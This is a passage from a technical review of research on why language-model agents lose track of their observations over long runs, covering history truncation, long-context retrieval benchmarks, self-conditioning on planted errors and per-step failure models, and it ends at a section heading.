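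Wan and colleagues ran agents in eight environments, including mazes and web shopping, to see whether a shorter history helped. Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. It scored 68.9 when the software let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to one. GPT-4o-mini improved less, from 64.6 with its full history to 66.0 with six rounds and 71.1 with the cut at 12. In ALFWorld, it scored 62.0 with its full history but 52.5 with six rounds, which suggests that it needed some of the older information.

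Cutting the history removes old observations along with old replies, so these scores cannot show which of them caused the problem. A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. Wan and colleagues generated one action from a long history and one from a short history at the same point in a run, then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action from the short history. Under the same periodic cuts, the model's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5 after training. Its attention to matching positions in earlier replies fell by more than 10%, a larger drop than for those replies as a whole. The training changed how the model treated its earlier text, but it may also have improved the agent in other ways.

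Copying should depend on the form of the agent's earlier replies, unlike treating their claims as evidence. If an experimenter reworded those replies in varied ways but kept their claims, copying should weaken and the evidence should remain. If copying is the cause, a history of uniform replies should do the most harm, even if none of them concern the current observation. If rewording made no difference, copying would be a poor explanation.

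### Training on actions but not observations

Developers often begin training an agent by having it imitate successful trajectories from a stronger model. For each token, the training loss measures how low a probability the model gave the correct token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Developers usually count only the tokens the agent wrote in this loss. Observations remain in the context, but the model receives no penalty for predicting them badly.

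This does not teach a model to ignore observations. If the next action depends on an error message, the model has to use the message to predict the action. But when the model can predict the action from the plan alone, it can do equally well without reading the result. It also gets no direct practice at predicting the results of its actions.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested a method called ActObs, which puts the observations back into the loss. With *A* for the action tokens and *O* for the observation tokens, the loss is

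*L* = −[Σ_*A* log *p* + *λ* Σ_*O* log *p*] / (|*A*| + *λ*|*O*|)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Setting *λ* to 0 gives the usual training, and ActObs normally sets it to 1. The method needs no extra data, because the observations are already in the trajectories.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 trajectories of work in a computer terminal. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens. They then gave both versions of each model the same reinforcement learning and tested them on the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on 225 code-editing tasks. The two versions had similar scores on Terminal-Bench before reinforcement learning, but their scores differed afterwards.

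| Test after reinforcement learning | Trained on actions only | Trained with ActObs |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks, 4B, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Terminal tasks, 4B, best of 16 attempts | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Terminal tasks, 8B, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Terminal tasks, 8B, best of 16 attempts | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Code editing, 4B, one attempt | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| Code editing, 8B, one attempt | 12.7% | 14.2% |

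ActObs helped in most of these tests, but it made the larger model less reliable on a single attempt at a terminal task. The gap for the smaller model over 16 attempts is within sampling error.

Control experiments tested whether the observations had to match the actions. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B ActObs model succeeded on 7.9% of single attempts. Pairing actions with observations from other trajectories cut this to 3.7%, so plausible but false consequences hurt performance. Replacing the observations with unrelated production logs left the score at 7.9%. At that stage, learning the real consequences had no visible advantage over learning to predict irrelevant text.

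The clearest finding is that the model trained on actions alone predicted terminal output worse than it had before any agent training. This was measured on 300 trajectories held back from training. ActObs improved these predictions, including those of error lines. A model that has lost some knowledge of what commands do may be worse at recognizing unexpected results. But a model that predicts observations well may still respond to them poorly, and better predictions also give the agent a stronger prior.

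Training alone more easily explains why grounding would be low than why it would decline. A weakness learned in training should already be present at step 5 of a run. It would grow by step 80 only if training had taught the model to handle long histories differently, perhaps because its examples were short. Zhang and colleagues did not compare early and late steps. If the replacement test showed an equal decline in models trained with and without observations in the loss, then leaving observations out of the loss would probably not be the cause of the decline.

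### Failure on long tasks without any loss of grounding

All these mechanisms would make agents fail more often on longer tasks, but so would the constant risk of error at each step described earlier. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, and one failed step ruins the task, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*H*. With *r* = 0.99, the probability of completing 100 steps is 37%. Luo and colleagues include the same calculation in their account of video reasoning, in which longer reasoning would go wrong more often even if the influence of the video never weakened.

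Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model of this kind fitted real results fairly well. The results came from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured each task's length by how long it took a person. Ord assumed a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the model predicts that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times that long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

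Later analyses of such data found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. In 2026 Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, whereas a loss of grounding would suggest that it rises. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty.

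Suppose an agent's per-step reliability is 0.999 on half of all tasks and 0.97 on the other half. Over the first 100 steps, it gets through 48% of tasks without failing. Over the next 100, it gets through 86% of those that remain. The agent seems to become more reliable only because it has already failed most of the hard tasks. Zhao proves that the same curve could arise even if the risk of failure rises within every task. A success curve therefore can neither establish nor rule out a loss of grounding.

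Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao gave each model the same problem at two lengths and scored only the steps that both versions shared. Doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the shared steps in all four experiments. The longer versions also had longer lists for the model to consult, which seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The reliability *r* can thus be lower in a long task from the first step, before the agent has accumulated any history that could outweigh its observations.

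## Experiments on finding information in long contexts

Zhao's models did worse on the same steps when they had longer lists to consult. Researchers use long-context tests to study this kind of effect without running an agent. They give a model one long text and ask a question that part of it answers, so they control the text's content, its length and where the answer appears.

### How retrieval tests work

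The basic experiment is the needle-in-a-haystack test. A researcher inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long document about something else (the haystack), then asks the model about that sentence. Repeating the test with different document lengths and needle positions shows where the model fails.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) drew attention to the effect of position by moving the document that contained an answer around among other documents. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) reports that in those experiments, models were most accurate when the answer was near the beginning or end and least accurate when it was in the middle. None of the models used information equally well at every position. Later tests found different patterns. In *HELMET* (2024), which used texts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with the text nearest the end, and in long inputs they often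 recalled the middle better than the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 11 positions and found no notable difference between them.

A plain needle test is easy partly because the needle and the question usually share words that the model can match. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes most of this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Chroma notes that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge, so a low score can reflect ignorance as well as poor search. Ignorance does not explain why scores fall as the text gets longer, however, because the model knows the same facts at every length. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation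 in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. The paper's proposed method, which adjusts how the model represents position, raised these scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the score still fell by almost half between the two lengths.

Other tests require the model to combine several facts. *RULER* (2024) includes tasks that ask models to follow a chain of references or collect items from across the text. It tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They scored perfectly on the plain needle test, but almost all of them did worse on the other tasks as the text got longer. In long texts, some models copied passages at random or answered from what they had learned in training. An agent late in a run might similarly rely on its training instead of its observations.

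### When the model can find the facts

A model that answers wrongly may have failed to find the relevant fact, or found it and failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, distinguished between these causes. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two parts. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding up three variables from a list of 50. In a separate request, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

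Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2 percentage points lower than on the short versions. Its accuracy on the sums fell sooner, dropping 59 points from a baseline of 96% by 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score dropped only 8 points.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. One problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then said it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on the sums and Mistral-7B lost 30 on the mathematics problems. Larger commercial models were less affected. GPT-4o got every sum right at every length and lost 7 points on the mathematics problems, and Gemini 2.0 did better on those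 problems with the spaces than without them.

In the strictest condition, Du and colleagues masked the padding, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Its input was then the same as in the short version, except that the evidence and question were up to 30,000 positions apart. They could do this only with the two open models.

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
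|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

These losses could come from the distance between the evidence and the question, but not from attention dilution, because the model doesn't attend to masked tokens. Du and colleagues connect the losses to an explanation from earlier work, that training exposes models to some positions more than others.

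A further condition kept the distance constant by placing the evidence directly before the question, with the spaces in front of both. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. The models could attend to the spaces in this condition, so diluted attention is again a possible cause. Each condition rules out only one of the two explanations, and length probably reduces performance in more than one way. The result matters for agents because their newest observation also sits at the end of a long context. But the result comes from two small models, and the commercial models' smaller losses elsewhere suggest that the effect shrinks as models improve.

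Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a fresh prompt containing only the recited text and the problem. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had less accuracy to recover, gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER. The remedy works only if the model can identify what is relevant, which is harder for an agent when it isn't yet clear what information it will need.

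### How the surrounding text matters

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests are informative because the task stayed the same as the text grew longer. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has some commercial interest in showing that models struggle with long inputs.

In the first test, Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some phrased much like the question and others only loosely related to it. The better models could find even the loosely related needles in short texts. As the texts got longer, accuracy fell faster for the loosely related needles than for the close matches.

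The second test added distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer but don't fit the question. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the text might also contain advice from a professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the text got longer. Claude models often declined to answer, while GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer. An agent's history is full of similar distractors. It may contain five listings of the same folder, or a price from before and after a discount. An agent that recalls the wrong one is using a real but outdated observation.

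Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack. All 18 models did better on average with the shuffled text than with coherent essays of the same length. Chroma has no explanation for this, but the result shows that performance depends on more than the number of competing tokens.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant extracts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the extracts. Letting models reason first improved both scores but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates of two events were not in the history, although they were.

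In the other test, models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. The model's own output became a large part of its context, unlike in the needle tests. Accuracy declined in every model, and some, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began producing words that were not in the input. Because the input and the output grew together, the test cannot show which caused the decline.

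### Scores in late 2026

Laboratories have most often used MRCR v2 to compare long-context models. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains that this test hides several requests in the same format, each with its response, in a long text. The model has to reproduce the response to a particular request, such as the fifth. The usual version hides eight requests.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. The trade publication R&D World reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, launched in November 2025, scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but 26.3% at a million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's 2026 announcement of that model, gives these results for the eight-needle version:

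| Length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Finding a specified passage in a million tokens is therefore nearly solved for the best models. MRCR v2 does not test the looser associations that NoLiMa does, and the announcement gives no other long-context score.

Anthropic has moved away from such tests. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covered MRCR v2 and GraphWalks, in which a model traces connections through a large network. For long context, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports only ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in runs that used up to a million tokens of context. This is good evidence that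 an agent can still do useful work with a long context. But the score combines short and long runs, so it cannot show whether the agent used its observations less well toward the end of long runs.

Retrieval scores and agent performance can also move in opposite directions. According to the technology site allthings.how, the score on MRCR v2 at a million tokens fell from 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for its successor, Opus 4.7. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. A coding agent can often reopen a file instead of remembering its contents. OpenAI describes an experimental Codex feature that similarly keeps earlier contexts searchable, so that GPT-6 Astra can look up an old test result missing from its notes.

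### Questions about an agent's history

Essays and conversations do not look much like the record of an agent's run. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated agent trajectories of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. In each, an agent tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. Every round, it queries a search tool, receives a list of candidates, makes a guess and learns how each attribute of its guess compares with the answer. The tested model reads this history and answers a question about it, such as whether an item appeared in the tool's results in two particular rounds.

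Fang and colleagues made two versions of every history. The knowledge-intensive version uses real Pokémon, so a model can draw on what it learned about them in training. The knowledge-free version replaces every name and attribute with a code, such as "Item_84", but keeps the same logic. The difference in scores was largest when the model had to work out the hidden item from the candidate lists. GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30 to 40% on the shorter histories with real names, while nearly every model scored close to zero with codes. Fang and colleagues conclude that models had been using knowledge from training to fill in what they failed to work out from the record. Codes may also be harder to keep apart than names, which would lower scores even if the models weren't relying on that knowledge.

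Average scores fell as context length increased, but at very different rates. Grok-4.1 stayed above 50 at 2 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined steeply beyond 256,000 tokens, to below 40 and below 30 respectively at a million. Open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 started lower and scored close to zero by a million. All of these models date from 2025, before the large gains on MRCR v2.

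The histories also came in two formats with similar total lengths. In the concise format, the tool returns only the items that satisfy every condition, and a history may run to hundreds of short rounds. In the verbose format, it returns a full list for each condition, so there are fewer rounds but each is much longer. GPT-4.1 gave these results at 128,000 tokens:

| Format | Question about | Tokens the model must go through for the evidence | Accuracy |
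|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Verbose | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy is lower when the model has to go through more text to find an answer, even though the total length is constant. Fang and colleagues attribute the higher scores on feedback questions in the verbose format to its having fewer rounds. In their view, a model can skip a block of irrelevant tool output more easily than keep track of hundreds of turns. But these questions also required only about a quarter as much text in the verbose histories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of rounds.

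A rule-based program wrote all these histories, so the tested models were reading another agent's record and had no earlier reasoning of their own to stay consistent with. The models also took no actions. *LOCA-bench* (2026) addresses the second limitation by testing agents that explore an environment through tools. It enlarges the environment without changing the task, for example by adding courses and announcements to a simulated university system, so the agent has to read more.

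### Old observations and the newest one

In the earlier expense claim example, most of these tests correspond to the agent having to recall, at step 80, a receipt it saw at step 12. They give good reason to expect agents to fail at this, especially smaller models, when the history contains similar receipts or the agent has to combine several. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent will ignore the receipt on its screen. The newest observation is at the end of the context, where *HELMET* found that recall was generally best.

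*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on runs of 400 records, presented one per step, with the model's own answers kept in its context. For each record, the model had to copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before. It became less reliable at recognizing old codes. After step 200, it missed 20 of 80 codes last seen 150 steps earlier and 8 of 80 last seen 300 steps earlier. It also wrongly reported 39 of 3,740 new codes as repeats, compared with 1 of 3,860 before step 200. It did not get worse at recognizing codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier.

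Errors in handling the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. The rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 2.3, so accuracy may have declined moderately. The contrast still suggests that a model can lose track of old observations while continuing to read new ones almost as well as before.

Serval's records were random, however, so the model had no reason to expect one code or number over another. When an agent neglects an observation, the observation usually conflicts with what the agent expected. Standard needle tests also lack this conflict, because nothing in the essays leads the model to expect a different answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a conflict to NoLiMa by planting a fact that contradicts common knowledge. The planted fact conflicts with what the model learned in training, but not with anything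 the model itself has written.

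## Experiments that separate the number of steps from the length of the context

As an agent works, it takes more steps, its context grows, and the context fills with its own earlier answers, some of them wrong. Any of these could explain a decline in performance late in a run. Three studies have tried to separate these possible causes using artificial tasks made of easy steps. The experimenters can check every answer, so they can also see which part of a step goes wrong.

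### A running sum with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word. It had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total, without writing out any reasoning. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

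The experiments used two measures of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, which falls as the runs continue even if the risk of a mistake at each step is constant. Turn accuracy is the share of turns on which the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. An earlier mistake is not counted again, so a fall in turn accuracy means that the model has become less reliable.

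The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant turn accuracy of 99% would reach that point after 69 turns. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up words and adding numbers separately, models stayed nearly perfect over long runs. But accuracy declined slowly when a model received each number directly and added it to its own previous total, and faster when it also had to look the number up.

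The number of turns did not have a consistent effect when the total number of words was fixed. Qwen3-32B did worse when those words were spread over many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn.

### Errors planted in the history

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and nearly the same length, so they differed mainly in how many of the totals were wrong.

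Most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every total in the history was correct, which is an effect of the longer run. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, and this additional loss is called self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the errors in it increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, and that a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

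Training models to reason before answering removed self-conditioning. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they presumably worked out the sum from the words they had received. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue a correct result instead of continuing a pattern of wrong answers. But the software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened the influence of those turns. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

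Prompting models on each turn to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, gave mixed results. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner and then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A newer experiment found self-conditioning in an agent task. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused Qwen3-8B partway through ALFWorld games and inserted extra turns into its history. Some contained invalid actions and the resulting error messages, and others contained neutral material of the same length. The insertions did not change the game or the number of actions remaining. The table shows the loss in success compared with an unedited history. The range covers insertions made a quarter of the way and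 halfway through.

| Turns inserted | Loss from failed actions (points) | Loss from neutral turns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3–4.7 | 0.9–2.3 |
| 2 | 5.7–6.0 | 3.0–3.8 |
| 3 | 8.2–8.8 | 5.6–5.9 |

Failures did more harm than neutral turns in every comparison, by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points. But on average, more than half of the loss also occurred with neutral turns, so much of it wasn't due to errors.

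Part of self-conditioning may be plain copying. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. After a tool call failed, the probability that a model would choose it again from a fixed set of candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text in the context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger open models that answer multiple-choice questions. When these models answered wrongly, they often repeated wrong answers from the context, and they became more susceptible to this as wrong answers accumulated.

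It is less certain how often this happens in ordinary agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA. They included cases such as an agent misjudging its progress from its own earlier output. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. A repeated mistake may simply mean that the agent never knew how to proceed.

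### Steps against tokens

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context more directly, using nine models and 10,664 trajectories. In three of the four task types, the model receives a series of operations. It tracks several account balances, follows one variable through assignments mixed with distractors, or applies edits in sequence to a short string.

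Mittal presented the same operations in three ways and measured how success changed as the number of operations rose from 2 to 32. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of operations doubles. The last column shows the success rates these slopes imply, assuming for illustration that every condition starts at 80%.

| Condition | What the model receives | Slope | Success with 32 operations, if 80% with 2 |
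|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 41% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | 20% |
| Padded | All operations in a single turn | −0.40 | 45% |

The padded condition started lower, and the natural condition did best at every length. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, while putting everything in one turn hardly changed the decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

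The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The padded condition suggests that dividing the work into turns is not the main problem, but more operations still mean more text in every condition. The compressed condition shortens the context by removing material the model may need. Isolating length would require adding irrelevant text while keeping the operations the same, which none of the three conditions does.

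Data from coding agents give some independent evidence that the number of steps matters. *ProgramDistill* (2026) varies how many dependent repairs an agent must make to a piece of software. From depth 1 to depth 8, the average score of nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth occurred by depth 4, but scores kept falling after that. They also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths. However, if every level of depth carried the same risk as the first, the score at depth 8 would be 0.834^8, or about 23%. This comparison is rough because it averages over models of different ability, but these scores are not evidence that agents became less reliable as they worked.

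Mittal reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising risk of error. But Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after their first mistake. If a step counts as wrong when it inherits an earlier error, accuracy will fall even if the risk of a new error stays constant. One lasting mistake in about a quarter of the runs still on track would then be enough to produce the reported drop. Sinha's turn accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't count an inherited error again.

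The fourth type of task is closest to real agent work. The agent must follow a hidden chain for a set number of links, and it can find each link only by inspecting the previous one. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 100% with four links to 13% with 16. Misreading a result could cause these drops, but so could losing count of the links or writing an invalid tool call, and the success rates do not separate these causes.

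The scores are also noisy. All are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each model and length. For example, Qwen2.5-7B appears to improve from 7% with four links to 33% with 16. The models are old and mostly small or inexpensive, such as Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. On a newer set of terminal tasks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs.

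Mittal also projects the results onto well-known benchmarks, but the projections do not follow from the stated law. With the reported average reliability of 0.61 per step, the probability of completing eight steps is 0.61^8, or about 0.02, but the paper gives 0.42. For 100 steps, the paper gives 0.24, although the law implies a probability of effectively zero. No constant reliability fits both projections, since the first requires about 0.90 per step and the second about 0.99. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could produce such a slow decline, but the paper describes a different calculation.

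A collapse within 16 steps is also not inevitable. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code derived from a text, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call without altering a digit. With the better of two hosting services, it produced the correct hash in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer. Another 71 runs never reached one, though some of these were development runs that Pai and Xian aborted.

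### When a shorter history helps

Sinha and colleagues also showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. The shorter this window was, the longer the model stayed accurate, which seems to contradict Mittal's result. The results differ because the two tasks require the model to remember different things.

In the running sum, a model needs only the latest total, the next word and the dictionary. Removing older turns while keeping the dictionary in view therefore removes mistakes and distracting text without removing useful information. Because both are removed at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing fewer mistakes and how much from having less to read. Keeping only recent turns also cannot correct a wrong total, because the latest total is carried forward.

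Mittal's tasks require more, because account balances and variables keep their values until the next change, even if the last one was 20 turns ago. If each message has a one-in-ten chance of reassigning a variable and the window holds five messages, the window will contain the latest assignment only 41% of the time. The compressed condition carries some state forward to fill such gaps, but if that state is incomplete or wrong, the model can no longer check it against the original messages. The steeper decline may therefore reflect missing information more than any benefit of a long context.

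The information a model needs can include its own earlier reasoning. In the MD5 task, success collapsed when the software removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Pai and Xian then put the same text back as ordinary replies rather than in the separate channel that gpt-oss uses for reasoning. The model still failed, usually within 12 to 24 calls, so it depended on the form of its record as well as the content. The Qwen3 thinking models did well without their earlier reasoning because they could recover the sum from the words and the dictionary.

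A shorter history should therefore help when what remains is accurate and sufficient for the next step, which is hard to guarantee in advance for a real agent. Observation masking keeps the agent's own text but removes the old inputs the agent could use to correct it.

### Scoring each part of a step

Overall accuracy cannot distinguish misreading the current input from forgetting an old one. Serval scored these two errors separately in the 400-record task described earlier, in which Qwen3-8B processed each record and reported repeated codes. The model also had to number its replies by adding one to its previous count.

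The risk of a first error in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. The result was almost the same on a second machine. The rise reflects both the false alarms and the long-distance misses reported earlier, and the long-distance misses could occur only late in the run.

For codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model's hit rate was 94% early and 96% late, while its false alarm rate rose from 0.03% to 1.0%. In terms of signal detection theory, sensitivity (*d′*) fell from about 5.0 to 4.1, and the criterion (*c*) fell from about 0.95 to 0.28. The lower criterion means the model became less cautious about reporting a signal, whereas human watchers usually become more cautious. The early figures are approximate because they depend on a single false alarm. The task also became harder, because each new code had more old ones to resemble.

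Self-conditioning does not seem to explain the whole rise. Serval repeated the analysis using only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. On the first machine, the error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though eight errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

The count was even more reliable than the processing of the current record, with no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total, which may be why the count stayed accurate when Sinha's running sum did not.

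Serval also made the comparison that Mittal's study lacks, by adding irrelevant text without adding steps. A block of unrelated prose and invented codes appeared before each new message and was then removed from the history, so the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. The model now lost count in all 20 runs on both machines. Errors in processing the current record did not clearly change, although on one machine the data are consistent with an increase of up to 62%. A list of the codes already seen reduced mistakes in recognizing repeats but also made the model lose count in every run. Extra text can therefore cause failures even when the number of steps is fixed, but a 14% increase is so small that the placement or form of the text probably mattered more than its length.

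These results all come from one small model with its reasoning switched off. Larger models were better at recognizing repeats. After step 173, the risk of a first error was about 28 times lower for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-8B.

### Trusting one's own record

The studies by Sinha and Serval both show that models can keep reading simple new input correctly over hundreds of steps. Models are worse at recalling old input, especially over long distances, and Mittal's compressed condition suggests that a lot can depend on still having that input. Neither result shows what a model does when new input contradicts something it has already written.

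To test this, Serval changed the count in one of the model's stored replies, at about step 100, to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. It could in principle have counted the messages, but its instructions were to carry the count forward, and nothing in the next message contradicted the error. The model therefore wrongly relied on its own record rather than ignoring a new observation. In a second set of 20 runs, Serval put an exact reminder of the true count before every later message, and the model returned to the correct number within two steps each time.

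Newer models also respond to the actions recorded in their history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each take over at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid. The models got 66% of upcoming entries right after a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a neutral note. When Pakhomov and colleagues instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

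A model that trusted the rewritten record would have no reason to check that entry. But this cannot be the full explanation, because most of the loss came from other entries. The note and the rewritten action also differed in more than their truth, since the note appeared as a message from the user. Still, the result shows a limit of experiments that correct a model's history. Correcting the text of the running sum also corrects the total, which exists only in the text, but removing an agent's mistake from the record does not undo its effects on the environment.

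The closest test of whether the model follows new input or its own record is a further experiment in which Serval gave one reminder of the true count, just after the model's first counting error. Irrelevant text preceded every message for 200 steps. The model lost count in 15 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those 15 it continued from its own wrong number, with no visible effect from the reminder. When the reminder appeared alongside the irrelevant text before every message from the second onward, the model never lost count. When neutral text of the same length replaced these repeated reminders, it lost count in 19 of 20 runs.

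If models become harder to correct as a run goes on, late reminders should fail more often than early ones. Of the 15 reminders, four of the eight given before step 100 had no effect, compared with one of the seven given after it. The sample is too small to show that the model became easier to correct, but there is no sign that it became harder.

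## Experiments that change what the model sees partway through

Serval's reminders contradicted a model's own record of a count. Other researchers have run larger experiments on the same principle, in which they let a model or an agent work for a while, then remove, replace or add something it can see. These are the most direct tests of grounding, but the largest effects come from models reasoning about a single image, which differs from an agent's run.

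### Removing the image

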